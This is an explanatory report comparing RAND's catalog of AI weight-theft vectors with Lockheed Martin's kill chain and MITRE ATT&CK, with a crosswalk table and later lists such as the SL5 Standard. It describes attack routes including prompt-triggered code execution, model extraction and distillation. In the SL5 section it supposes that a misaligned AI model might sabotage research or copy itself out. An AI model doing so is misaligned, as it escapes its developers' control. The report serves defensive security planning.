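# Catalogs of AI weight theft compared with MITRE's attack matrices and kill chains

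## What are attack matrices, kill chains and weight-theft catalogs?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model without its developer. Since 2023, researchers have compiled weight-theft catalogs, which list the ways a thief could get a copy. The best known, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), has 38 entries. Computer security already had two ways of describing attacks, kill chains and attack matrices. A kill chain divides an intrusion into ordered stages, each of which a defender may be able to interrupt. An attack matrix is a table of attackers' aims, with the known ways of achieving each aim listed underneath. The standard matrix is ATT&CK, which the non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains.

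The lists overlap because they all describe break-ins. They differ mostly because they were made for different purposes. Incident responders at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin wrote the kill chain to learn from attacks on their own network. MITRE's researchers built ATT&CK to test whether their sensors detected an intruder. RAND compiled its catalog to work out how much protection model weights need.

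### Why a copy of the weights is enough

RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights are the product of that spending. A rival who wants to reproduce them needs the training data, computing power and algorithmic know-how, while a thief with a copy needs only two other things, by RAND's count.

One is computing power for inference, which means running the finished model. RAND put the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At that price, the sum reported for training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. A thief would still have to own or rent machines big enough to hold the model, but that is far easier than training it. The other is the architecture, the structure of the model before training begins. Many more employees need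 to know the architecture than need to read the weights, and an engineer could memorize it and leave with it. A thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights.

A stolen copy runs without the developer's usage restrictions and monitoring, and nobody can recall it. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

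Weights are also more practical to guard than the architecture. The files run to terabytes, so an unauthorised copy is easier to notice, and most uses of a model don't require anyone to read the whole file. So it makes some sense to catalog weight theft separately.

### The Lockheed Martin kill chain

The phrase "kill chain" comes from American military targeting doctrine, where it names six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, carried the idea over to computer intrusions. They had in mind patient, well-funded attackers who come back year after year, and they gave the intrusion seven stages:

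1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponization: the attacker packs malicious code, typically a remote access tool joined to an exploit, into something deliverable such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target, in their experience mostly by email attachment, website or USB stick.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, through a software flaw or because a user lets it.
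5. Installation: a backdoor gives the attacker a lasting presence.
6. Command and control: the compromised machine calls out to a server from which the attacker steers it.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came for, usually collecting data and sending it out.

Their central claim is that the attacker has to get through every stage, so "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". They set out the stages in a table against six things a defender can do: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. At the exploitation stage, for example, monitoring software on the machine can detect the exploit, a patch denies it, and a memory protection called data execution prevention can disrupt it once it starts. A company can see from the empty cells where to spend money next.

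The evidence comes from March 2009, when Lockheed Martin's team caught an email that appeared to come from a professional association for aerospace engineers. Its PDF attachment exploited a flaw that Adobe had documented but not yet patched. A second email came the next day with the same sender address and the same malicious installer. Nearly three weeks later, a third arrived with a new sender, new recipients, a new subject and a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw the defenders didn't know about. But the attackers had reused the backdoor, the encryption method and an internet address from the second attempt, and the defenders blocked the message using what they had already learned.

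This case supports one half of the argument well. An attacker with a new exploit has changed only one link, and if the other links are old, the exploit may be wasted. The support is weaker for the half that people usually quote, because the case consists of three emails from a single campaign, picked by the team that stopped them. Hutchins and colleagues also give an illustration of three attempts over seven months, in which defences that worked in December fail in March because the attacker has changed the packaging and the delivery route. They conclude that resilience comes from defences at as many stages as possible. So one working block stops one attempt, provided that the attempt has to pass through the blocked stage.

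Later critics focused on that proviso. In an introduction to the subject, Microsoft notes that attackers do not always follow every stage, and points to the Unified Kill Chain, an 18-stage model that Paul Pols developed in 2017 with the security firm Fox-IT and Leiden University. *Unified Kill Chain*, a set of online notes on the model, lists the faults Pols wanted to fix. Lockheed Martin's kill chain concentrates on malware crossing a network's perimeter, so it leaves out attacks inside the network, and real attackers bypass phases. ATT&CK covers the inside of the network but does not put its tactics in chronological order.

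Pols merged the two. *The Unified Kill Chain*, another online summary, makes social engineering (manipulating people into unsafe actions) a separate phase between delivery and exploitation. It also has a phase for pivoting, in which the attacker uses one compromised system to reach others. Hutchins and colleagues wanted defenders to detect attacks as early in the chain as possible, whereas the Unified Kill Chain recommends several layers of defence, concentrated on the phases most common in attacks. That is probably the sounder advice if attackers can skip phases, because even a perfect block on a phase achieves nothing if the attacker skips it.

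### ATT&CK

MITRE started ATT&CK to give two of its own teams a common list of intruder behaviour, according to Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) in *MITRE ATT&CK*. From 2010, MITRE ran a research environment on a live part of its corporate network, where one team imitated known intruders and the other tried to spot them. The first team needed the list to write its scenarios and the second to measure its progress. Both assumed that the intruder was already inside the network. The first version, from September 2013, covered Windows networks. The public release in May 2015 had 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

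It has grown a good deal since. MITRE now keeps separate matrices for mobile devices and industrial control systems beside the main one, Enterprise, which covers company networks and cloud services. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October give the size of version 20, released on 13 October 2026:

| Part of ATT&CK | What it records | Number in Enterprise v20 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | The attacker's immediate aim | 15 |
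| Technique | A way of achieving a tactic | 227 |
| Sub-technique | A narrower variant of one technique | 479 |
| Group | A named set of intruders and the techniques they have used | 178 |
| Campaign | One run of related intrusions | 57 |
| Mitigation | A class of safeguard that can stop a technique | 44 |
| Detection strategy | An approach to recognising a technique in use | 703 |

A tactic is the goal of an action, and a technique is a way to achieve it. For example, an intruder who wants passwords is using the tactic Credential Access. One technique for this is extracting stored credentials from an operating system, and its sub-techniques distinguish the places where the system keeps them. Procedures are the level below, and they record how a particular group did this on a particular occasion.

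The same act can belong to different tactics, depending on the intruder's purpose. Strom and colleagues give the example of deleting files, which is a way of hiding if the intruder wants to remove evidence but falls under the tactic Impact if the intruder wants to cripple the victim. A technique can also have several tactic labels. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the tactics have no fixed order and an intrusion may use only some of them, whereas the kill chain's phases come in sequence.

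Groups, mitigations and detection strategies make the table useful to defenders. A defender can look up a group to find its techniques, then look up each technique to find the safeguards that might stop it and the traces it tends to leave. When Strom and colleagues revised their paper in March 2020, ATT&CK still treated a campaign as a kind of group, and its advice on detection was a block of text attached to each technique. MITRE reworked that defensive material in version 18, in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) described this as the biggest change in the release. Each detection strategy now has its own entry, with separate analytics (the concrete rules for spotting the behaviour) for different platforms.

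Strom and colleagues warn against two misuses of ATT&CK. The first is treating it as an exhaustive list of attack vectors against software; they refer readers to other MITRE projects for that. The second is treating it as a checklist. They call full coverage unrealistic because many techniques look like ordinary work and each can take forms that nobody has recorded yet. MITRE fills the matrix mainly from public reports of real intrusions, so a technique may be missing only because nobody has published a case.

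Anyone who compares another list with ATT&CK has to state the version. MITRE's *Version History* shows a major release every spring and autumn in recent years, with minor releases in between, mostly for corrections. One minor release, v20.1, has followed version 20. The totals rise slowly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 14 Enterprise tactics, 216 techniques and 475 sub-techniques for October 2025.

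Version 19 split Defense Evasion in two on 28 April 2026, bringing the number of tactics to fifteen, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April. SCYTHE, a security vendor, explains that techniques that hide the intruder now come under Stealth, while those that break the defender's ability to detect anything come under Defense Impairment. Every older report or coverage map that refers to Defense Evasion needs revising. Stealth has kept the old tactic's identifier, TA0005, so software that reads an old mapping by number may file a technique under Stealth when it now belongs under Defense Impairment.

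### What a weight-theft catalog lists

Each entry in RAND's catalog is an attack vector, meaning a distinct way to get closer to the weights, even if it isn't enough on its own to steal them. The 38 vectors fall into nine categories, which range from running unauthorised code to gaining physical access and recruiting insiders. RAND calls them a subset of the wider kill chain, limited to the parts that directly help an attacker reach the weights, gain access to them and get them out.

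Writers on this subject use "vector" to mean different things. For Hutchins and colleagues, a delivery vector is the route a malicious package takes to its target. Strom and colleagues mean software weaknesses when they say that ATT&CK does not list every attack vector. RAND uses the word much more broadly, to include bribery, an armed break-in and a military takeover.

RAND drew on the MITRE frameworks, including ATLAS, MITRE's matrix of attacks on AI systems. It didn't borrow their structure because it wanted to cover weight theft in more depth and avoid burdening readers outside the security industry with extra terminology. The catalog is intended for policymakers as well as the security teams of AI companies, among others. For each vector, RAND collected expert estimates of which classes of attacker could carry it out, then used those estimates to recommend levels of protection. Kill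 chains and ATT&CK don't have such a rating built in, and their purposes don't require one.

### One theft in three forms

In a simple invented example, an attacker steals an AI company's weights without using malware. The attacker finds out which engineers work on training and sends one of them a link to a false sign-in page, where the engineer enters a password. The attacker then signs in as the engineer, finds a checkpoint (a copy of the weights that the training software saves during training) in a cloud storage folder that the account can read, and copies it out.

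| Step | Kill chain stage | ATT&CK v20 | RAND vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker picks out the engineer | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | None |
| Attacker sends the link | Delivery | Initial Access: Phishing, with the sub-technique Spearphishing Link | Social engineering |
| Engineer enters the password | Exploitation, of a person | Part of the same technique | Social engineering |
| Attacker signs in as the engineer | No clear stage | Initial Access: Valid Accounts | Social engineering |
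| Attacker finds and takes the checkpoint | Actions on objectives | Discovery, then Collection | Additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data, if the folder is poorly guarded |
| Attacker sends the file out | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration | None of its own |

The story only partly fits the kill chain. Weaponization fits badly because there is no malicious code to pack, and installation and command and control do not happen. The tools that Hutchins and colleagues assign to those two stages, such as intrusion detection on the machine and on the network, would have little to detect. If the email had carried a backdoor, the attack would have included all seven stages.

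The remaining chances to break the chain are at delivery and at the last stage. At delivery, a wary engineer or a web filter could stop the attack. For the last stage, their table lists audit logs, decoy systems and bandwidth limits. Bandwidth limits are unusually promising for protecting weights because the files are so large. At 100 megabits per second, transferring one terabyte takes about 22 hours.

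ATT&CK classifies attacks in more detail, dividing techniques into sub-techniques. Picus Security, another vendor, gives spearphishing links and attachments as its example. An analyst could instead reasonably file this email under Phishing for Information, a Reconnaissance technique for messages that seek secrets and do not try to run code. If the attacker posed as a colleague, a further label applies. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) describes a new parent technique, Social Engineering, with Impersonation and Email Spoofing beneath it.

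The most useful entry is Valid Accounts. Strom and colleagues warn that using a legitimate account seldom justifies an alarm by itself, because accounts are used all day. A defender should record the activity and judge it in context. In this theft, the sign-in will probably go unnoticed, so it is more useful to ask whether this engineer has any reason to read an entire checkpoint at this hour.

RAND's version is the shortest, with one certain vector, social engineering, and possibly a second, bypassing the primary security system. The second applies only if the folder held a spare copy of the weights under looser rules than the main store. Better training against phishing would not have removed that weakness. RAND's entry describes a condition of the victim's systems, which the company can look for before an attack, whereas ATT&CK describes what intruders do and so covers the spare copy only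 when somebody takes it.

RAND's catalog, ATT&CK and the kill chain divide attacks into different units. RAND's single vector for social engineering corresponds to at least two ATT&CK techniques, and the last stage of the kill chain includes what ATT&CK divides among Discovery, Collection and Exfiltration. The totals, 38 vectors for RAND and 227 techniques for ATT&CK, therefore don't show which list is more complete.

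## How was the RAND list of 38 vectors built, and what lists followed it?

RAND published the catalog in May 2024, after an interim report in 2023. Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur and Jeff Alstott worked on both. They began by sorting attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) according to the people, time, money and infrastructure behind an operation. OC1 is roughly one person with limited professional skill, several days and up to $1,000. OC5 is roughly 1,000 specialists with several years, up to $1 billion and state backing.

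The recommended security levels, SL1 to SL5, match these classes one for one. The researchers therefore had to divide the list so that it separated attacks an amateur can carry out from those only a state can.

### What the catalog counts as theft

RAND limits the catalog to the theft, copying or mimicry of the weights of frontier models, meaning models at least as capable as the best of their time. Mimicry covers model distillation, in which someone sends a model many queries and trains a second model on the answers. The second model then behaves like the original, although nobody has accessed the original file. In model extraction, the attacker uses the answers to work out the weights themselves. RAND cites researchers who used ordinary customer access to recover one part of the weights of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrices.

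The catalog excludes attacks that only damage a model, because RAND leaves integrity and availability (whether anyone has tampered with a model, and whether it stays in service) to other work. It therefore has no entry for poisoning training data. RAND also leaves out the secrecy of training data, source code and architecture, and the misuse of a model through its normal interface. Prompt injection, in which crafted text manipulates a model's behaviour, is included only if it leads to code execution.

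RAND omitted these attacks because it considers them less likely to be part of a weight theft. But if a company uses a model for security work, such as detecting malicious network traffic, RAND says that manipulating the model may bring an attacker closer to the weights.

### Interviews and literature

The methods chapter reports interviews with 32 experts, although the conclusion says 31. Eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and six held other senior posts there. Six were government national security staff who specialised in information security, and six were prominent in the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier AI organisations. The other two specialised in insider threats.

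By that count, at least 18 of the 32 had worked for the kind of company that holds the weights, so they presumably knew how such companies store and use them. They were less likely to be experts on burglary or blackmail, yet physical access and human intelligence (gaining access through people) account for 12 of the 38 vectors. The government interviewees may have supplied that expertise.

RAND drew the vectors mainly from published literature and the experts' suggestions, and kept the candidates that had enough evidence behind them. For most vectors, it cited real incidents from academic papers, government documents, commercial security reports and press coverage. The interviews mattered most for the security levels and recommendations.

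The researchers also looked at earlier classifications for ideas about structure, including ATT&CK, ATLAS, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Microsoft's list of ways machine learning can fail. The researchers don't claim to have found every attack vector, and they assume that state attackers have methods that security experts don't know about.

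### The nine categories

| Category | Number | Attack vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Flaws with a patch that the victim has not installed; reported flaws without a full patch; individual zero-days; direct access to zero-days at scale |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Social engineering; guessing or cracking passwords; exposed credentials; expanding illegitimate access |
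| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Weak encryption or authentication; intentional backdoors; code vulnerabilities; secret material that undermines a protocol |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Faulty configuration or a policy that nobody carries out; additional, less secure copies; alternative, less secure ways of gaining access |
| AI-specific attack vectors | 5 | Existing flaws in the ML stack; deliberate compromise of the ML supply chain; prompt-triggered code execution; model extraction; model distillation |
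| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Digital access to air-gapped networks; side-channel attacks; eavesdropping and wiretaps |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Direct access to sensitive systems; planted portable devices; access to devices elsewhere; evading physical access controls; penetrating hardware protection; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Services and equipment; outside code in the codebase; vendors with access to information |
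| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes and cooperation; extortion; candidate placement; organisational leverage; organisationally approved access |

A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker doesn't yet know about. The ML stack is the software and hardware developers use to train and run models. An air-gapped network has no connection to outside networks. A side-channel attack recovers secrets from the physical traces of computing, such as power use, sound or radio emissions.

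RAND says that it divided the vectors into nine categories "primarily for readability", and the headings do not follow a single principle. Some name a target, such as the access control system. Others name a method (human intelligence), the kind of access that the attack requires (nontrivial access), a technology ("AI-specific"), or whose systems the attacker goes after ("supply chain"). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's successor report, reuses the nine categories and explains them further.

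RAND also orders the vectors within categories. The four vectors for running unauthorised code all end with the attacker's commands running on the victim's machine, and RAND lists them roughly from the easiest flaw to obtain to the hardest. Even an attacker with little expertise can use a known flaw against a machine that nobody has updated, while a single zero-day costs between $10,000 and $2.5 million, according to the prices RAND cites.

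Usually only states can get zero-days in bulk. China, for example, requires people who find them to tell the government before they tell the product's maker. RAND lists bulk access separately because monitoring software and a few layers of defence may stop an attacker with two zero-days but fail against one with fifty.

Some of the physical vectors form a similar scale. An intruder may talk their way into a server room, a trained team may break in with weapons, or an army may seize the building. RAND needs separate entries for these because different attackers can carry them out and a company would need different defences. Someone who only wanted to describe intrusions might treat them as variants of one technique.

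### Where the categories overlap

RAND repeatedly admits in its appendix that many vectors could go in more than one category. Attackers run unauthorised code to steal credentials, compromise suppliers and undermine access control, and many other vectors are ways of getting code to run. RAND says that physical access could count as a subcategory of nontrivial access. It places the theft of secret material between undermining access control and compromising credentials. It describes exploiting flaws in the ML stack as an AI-specific form of running unauthorised code and of finding weaknesses in the supply chain.

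Backdoors are the clearest case of overlap between categories. RAND says that they overlap significantly with supply chain attacks and tries to separate the two by purpose. A backdoor weakens the algorithms or cryptography of an access control system, whereas a supply chain attack gets the attacker into a system or network, usually to run code there. But RAND gives Operation Rubicon as an example of both. In that operation, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the encryption in its devices. Both labels are correct because the agencies controlled the supplier and planted the backdoor.

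An incident can also appear in several categories because it involved several steps. RAND's appendix uses Stuxnet, the malware operation against Iran's nuclear programme, as an example in three categories. The attackers used at least four zero-days. According to press reports, a mechanic plugged in a USB device, and the operation set up front companies and attacked five vendors to get the malware inside. Each of these steps has its own vector. Any classification of steps would list Stuxnet in several categories, whereas Operation Rubicon is a single act with two labels.

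Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a web page by the security company that Dan Lahav runs, describes the 38 vectors as "meaningfully distinct". This is fair if it means each vector gives a defender something separate to think about. But not every attack has exactly one place in the list. Two careful analysts could classify the same act differently, so anyone who counts incidents by category should first write down a rule for such cases. The number of vectors in a category is also a poor guide to risk. RAND lists seven physical vectors and three for the supply chain because it divided physical attacks more finely.

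### Why RAND did not use MITRE's structure

RAND chose not to use MITRE's structure so that it could concentrate on weight theft and spare readers outside the security industry extra terminology. That was a reasonable choice for policymakers, but it makes more work for security teams. A company that has already mapped its defences to ATT&CK can't check them against RAND's vectors until someone makes a table matching the two lists. RAND also grouped its security measures under AI-specific headings instead of those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, but it supplied a mapping for readers who know that framework. No table in the report maps the vectors to MITRE's matrices.

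RAND calls the vectors a subset of the kill chain, using "kill chain" to mean the set of all actions that attackers take in a cyber operation, although it cites Lockheed Martin, whose kill chain is a sequence. RAND's categories are not in sequence, so the headings don't show whether an attack comes early or late in an intrusion.

"Subset" is also imprecise, because some of the vectors don't involve a computer. A military takeover, for example, is hard to place in any of the seven stages of Lockheed Martin's kill chain.

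### Later lists with the same categories

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reprinted the list without its definitions or feasibility scores. The table has the same nine categories and 38 lines, but only 37 different vectors. It lists alternative ways of gaining access twice and omits access to secret material, evidently by mistake. The original is therefore the better source to cite.

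The essay also presents the vectors, which RAND selected for weight theft, as potential threats to AI systems generally. Nevo proposes a national programme to protect these systems from theft, malicious modification and sabotage. One of Nevo's examples is a foreign adversary that plants backdoors in AI systems for use in wartime. The list partly covers this under deliberate compromise of the ML supply chain, but it has no entry for poisoning training data.

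Nevo groups the proposed remedies under five separate headings: hardware, software, personnel, facilities and integrated security operations. The nine categories show how varied the threats are, but Nevo doesn't use them to organise the remedies.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues changed the list more because they were protecting algorithmic insights rather than model weights. These insights are techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, such as a more efficient way of training. An insight may exist as code, on a slide or only in a researcher's head, and some are short enough to pass on in conversation. The team, which included Nevo and Henry Bradley from the 2024 report, consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed in their own time. The resulting list has 44 vectors in the same nine categories.

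| Category | Weights (2024) | Algorithmic insights (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 |
| Undermining access control | 4 | 2 |
| Bypassing security | 3 | 2 |
| AI-specific attack vectors | 5 | 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 9 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 9 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 |
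| Total | 38 | 44 |

The four categories at the top of the table, which cover conventional computer intrusion, shrank from 15 vectors to 10, while nontrivial access, physical access and human intelligence together grew from 15 to 25. The difference in size between weights and insights explains much of this change. A hidden camera can record an entire insight from a screen but can't copy terabytes of weights, though it may capture a password that helps in stealing them.

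Comparing the two lists by name, 30 of the original 38 vectors remain, 8 have gone and 14 are new. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mark only six as new contributions specific to insights:

- risks from former employees
- elicitation, which means drawing information out of people
- external surveillance
- internal surveillance
- shoulder surfing, which means reading someone's screen over their shoulder
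- poisoned training data that leads a model to leak insights later

Some of the other eight seem to be material that the 2024 report covered under other vectors, which would explain part of the growth from 38 to 44. "Front operations and ruses" is now a supply chain vector, whereas the 2024 report mentioned Stuxnet's front companies under vendors. Seduction is now listed as a form of human intelligence. The 2024 report mentioned one-night stands only as a way into an employee's home, under physical access to devices in other locations.

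It is harder to tell why password cracking, intentional backdoors and zero-days at scale no longer have entries, since all three could still help someone steal a company's research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' criteria for including a vector may explain this. Among other conditions, a vector had to require distinct security measures, be clearly distinguishable to security professionals, and either differ from the 2024 vectors or need modification to apply to insights. The last condition could have removed threats that work the same way against weights and insights. But the researchers also say that most of the 44 vectors come directly from the 2024 report, so they can't have applied it very strictly.

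A company therefore shouldn't use the 2026 list as a replacement for the original. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a company to meet a suitable security level for its weights first and then add measures to protect its insights.

### The SL5 Standard's six kinds of attack

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) do not include an itemised catalog in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote the standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The task force aims to make SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, achievable by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1 is a preliminary draft from March 2026, and the SL5 Task Force (2026) updated it on 4 June.

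Thiergart and colleagues name six kinds of attack in their threat model: insider threats, supply-chain tampering, physical break-ins, network attacks, side-channel attacks, and inputs crafted to subvert an AI system. These kinds differ greatly in how many RAND vectors they cover. Network attacks presumably cover most of the first four RAND categories, which contain 15 vectors in total, while side-channel attacks are a single RAND vector. Distillation isn't among the six, but the list of things to protect includes a model's outputs because someone could use them to distil or reverse engineer the model.

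A short list is enough for Thiergart and colleagues because they focus on one main class of attacker, with the same resources as RAND's OC5, and can assume that it will be able to try almost any attack. RAND needed many entries because it had to say which attackers could carry out which attacks.

Thiergart and colleagues also aim to protect more than RAND does. Their objectives are the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the most sensitive models, together with research, software, inputs and outputs. They treat a misaligned or compromised AI model as a kind of insider, because it might sabotage research or copy itself out. RAND's five classes of attacker include only people and organisations. The draft has no safeguards specific to misaligned models yet, though Thiergart and colleagues expect many defences against states to work against such models too.

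The lists classify poisoned training data differently because they serve different purposes. RAND omits it because it is unlikely to be part of a weight theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list it as an AI-specific vector that can make a model leak insights. Thiergart and colleagues put it under supply chain security because outside data, like a hardware component, can arrive already compromised. They recommend that companies isolate such data until automated checks and human reviewers have cleared it.

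The standard is organised mainly by type of defence, in five streams: network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain security. Its detailed requirements are an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, an established catalog of security controls, so they state only what SL5 adds or changes. Thiergart and colleagues chose this form partly so that organisations already using NIST's controls could adopt the standard more easily. RAND had accepted a less familiar structure to explain AI-specific threats clearly. Both choices make sense, since a standard has to fit into a security team's existing work and RAND also wanted policymakers to follow its argument.

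The drawback is that nobody can check the standard's threats one by one to confirm that each has a control. For example, its discussion of AI chips describes composition attacks, in which an attacker combines several permitted operations to get data out. Thiergart and colleagues say current chips have no mechanism to prevent these attacks. The sentence on attack vectors doesn't mention them, so a company that used only that sentence as its checklist could miss them.

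These later works are not independent checks on RAND's list. Nevo worked on the 2024 report, the essay and the 2026 report, and the SL5 Task Force took its goal from RAND. In their acknowledgments, both RAND in 2024 and the SL5 Task Force thank Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, former head of security at Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, former head of security at Google Cloud. When the lists agree, it may be because the same people were consulted.

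## How do the 38 vectors map onto MITRE's intrusion matrix?

The table below matches RAND's vectors to ATT&CK techniques. The matches are this report's own reading of the two lists, and neither RAND nor MITRE has endorsed them. By this reading, 7 of the 38 vectors have a close match in ATT&CK, 23 have a partial match and 8 have none.

ATT&CK covers most of the acts that RAND describes, but few entries correspond one to one.

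### The crosswalk

The ratings follow these rules:

- Close: one technique, with its sub-techniques, covers most of the cases RAND describes.
- Partial: ATT&CK covers only some of the cases, scatters them over several techniques, or has no equivalent of the feature that separates the vector from its neighbours.
- None: no technique describes the act itself, even if ATT&CK covers the steps before or after it.

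Another analyst would probably change a few ratings. For example, exposed credentials count as a close match because ATT&CK's Unsecured Credentials covers passwords and keys left in files. But RAND also includes passwords on sticky notes and credentials intercepted on the way to a server. Someone who gave those cases more weight could call the match partial.

These are the ratings for the four categories of conventional computer intrusion, with sub-techniques in brackets:

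| RAND vector | Nearest ATT&CK techniques | Match |
|---|---|---|
| **Running unauthorised code** | | |
| Flaws with a patch that the victim has not installed | Exploit Public-Facing Application; Exploitation for Client Execution; Exploitation of Remote Services; Exploitation for Privilege Escalation | Partial |
| Reported flaws without a full patch | The same four | Partial |
| Individual zero-days | The same four, plus Obtain Capabilities and Develop Capabilities | Partial |
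| Direct access to zero-days at scale | Obtain Capabilities (Vulnerabilities) | Partial |
| **Compromising existing credentials** | | |
| Social engineering | Social Engineering; Phishing | Close |
| Guessing or cracking passwords | Brute Force | Close |
| Exposed credentials | Unsecured Credentials | Close |
| Expanding illegitimate access | OS Credential Dumping, Input Capture, Valid Accounts, Remote Services and many others | Partial |
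| **Undermining the access control system** | | |
| Weak encryption or authentication | Forge Web Credentials; Exploitation for Credential Access | Partial |
| Intentional backdoors | Supply Chain Compromise; Weaken Encryption | Partial |
| Code vulnerabilities | Exploitation for Privilege Escalation; Exploitation for Credential Access; Modify Authentication Process | Partial |
| Secret material that undermines a protocol | Unsecured Credentials (Private Keys); Obtain Capabilities (Code Signing Certificates); Forge Web Credentials | Partial |
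| **Bypassing the primary security system** | | |
| Faulty configuration or a policy that nobody carries out | Exploit Public-Facing Application; Data from Cloud Storage | Partial |
| Additional, less secure copies | Data from Cloud Storage; Data from Information Repositories | Partial |
| Alternative, less secure ways of gaining access | External Remote Services; Valid Accounts | Partial |

The other five categories vary more:

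| RAND vector | Nearest ATT&CK techniques | Match |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-specific attack vectors** | | |
| Existing flaws in the ML stack | Exploit Public-Facing Application and the other exploitation techniques | Partial |
| Deliberate compromise of the ML supply chain | Supply Chain Compromise | Partial |
| Prompt-triggered code execution | Exploit Public-Facing Application, if the model is online | Partial |
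| Model extraction | | None |
| Model distillation | | None |
| **Nontrivial access to data or networks** | | |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | Replication Through Removable Media; Exfiltration Over Physical Medium | Partial |
| Side-channel attacks | | None |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | Network Sniffing; Audio Capture | Partial |
| **Unauthorised physical access** | | |
| Direct access to sensitive systems | Hardware Additions | Partial |
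| Planted portable devices | Replication Through Removable Media | Close |
| Access to devices elsewhere | Hardware Additions | Partial |
| Evading physical access controls | Exploit Public-Facing Application, for online locks and cameras | Partial |
| Penetrating hardware protection | | None |
| Armed break-in | | None |
| Military takeover | | None |
| **Supply chain attacks** | | |
| Services and equipment | Supply Chain Compromise | Close |
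| Outside code in the codebase | Supply Chain Compromise (Compromise Software Dependencies and Development Tools) | Close |
| Vendors with access to information | Trusted Relationship | Close |
| **Human intelligence** | | |
| Bribes and cooperation | Social Engineering, if the recruiter deceives the employee | Partial |
| Extortion | Social Engineering, for some threats | Partial |
| Candidate placement | Generate Content, for forged employment documents | Partial |
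| Organisational leverage | | None |
| Organisationally approved access | | None |

The totals by category are:

| Category | Close | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Undermining the access control system | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| AI-specific attack vectors | 0 | 3 | 2 |
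| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Human intelligence | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 23 | 8 |

All eight unmatched vectors lie outside the four conventional categories. RAND's experts also disagreed least about the feasibility of attacks in those four, as one would expect, since security teams know them best. But even in those categories, only 3 of the 15 vectors have a close match in MITRE's matrix.

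How closely RAND's social engineering vector matches an ATT&CK technique depends on the version of ATT&CK. The *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, from the MITRE-affiliated Center for Threat-Informed Defense, defines version 19's Social Engineering technique as influencing users to take actions that give an attacker access or information. This is nearly the same as RAND's definition. In version 18, the nearest entries, such as Phishing, were narrower, so the match would have been partial.

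Many of the definitions behind these ratings predate version 20, in which MITRE added AI-focused techniques, so the five AI-specific ratings are the most likely to need revision.

### Code execution

RAND's four vectors for running unauthorised code depend on who knows about a flaw, whether a fix exists and how many flaws the attacker has. ATT&CK's exploitation techniques depend on where the intruder uses the flaw and for what purpose:

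- Exploit Public-Facing Application is for entering through a system that faces the internet.
- Exploitation for Client Execution is for attacking software on a user's machine, such as a browser.
- Exploitation of Remote Services is for reaching other machines inside the network.
- Exploitation for Privilege Escalation is for gaining more rights on a machine the intruder can already use.

A patched flaw, a partly patched flaw or a zero-day could serve any of these purposes, so three of RAND's vectors each match the same four techniques.

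MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018, since updated) gives examples of all three kinds of flaw, which RAND would put under three different vectors. The group Agrius made widespread attempts to exploit a 2018 flaw in Fortinet's security appliances after Fortinet had patched it. In the Cutting Edge campaign, intruders got around the stopgap protections for two flaws in Ivanti's remote-access products by exploiting a third. Another campaign is named after a zero-day in Versa Director, a network management product.

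A flaw can also move from one RAND vector to another as it ages. Attackers first used ProxyNotShell, a pair of flaws in Microsoft's email server, as a zero-day. RAND lists it among reported flaws without a full patch because Microsoft took months to fix it properly. An attack today on a company that still hasn't installed the fix would fall under patched flaws. MITRE, which records that the ransomware group Play used ProxyNotShell, has one technique for all three stages, Exploit Public-Facing Application.

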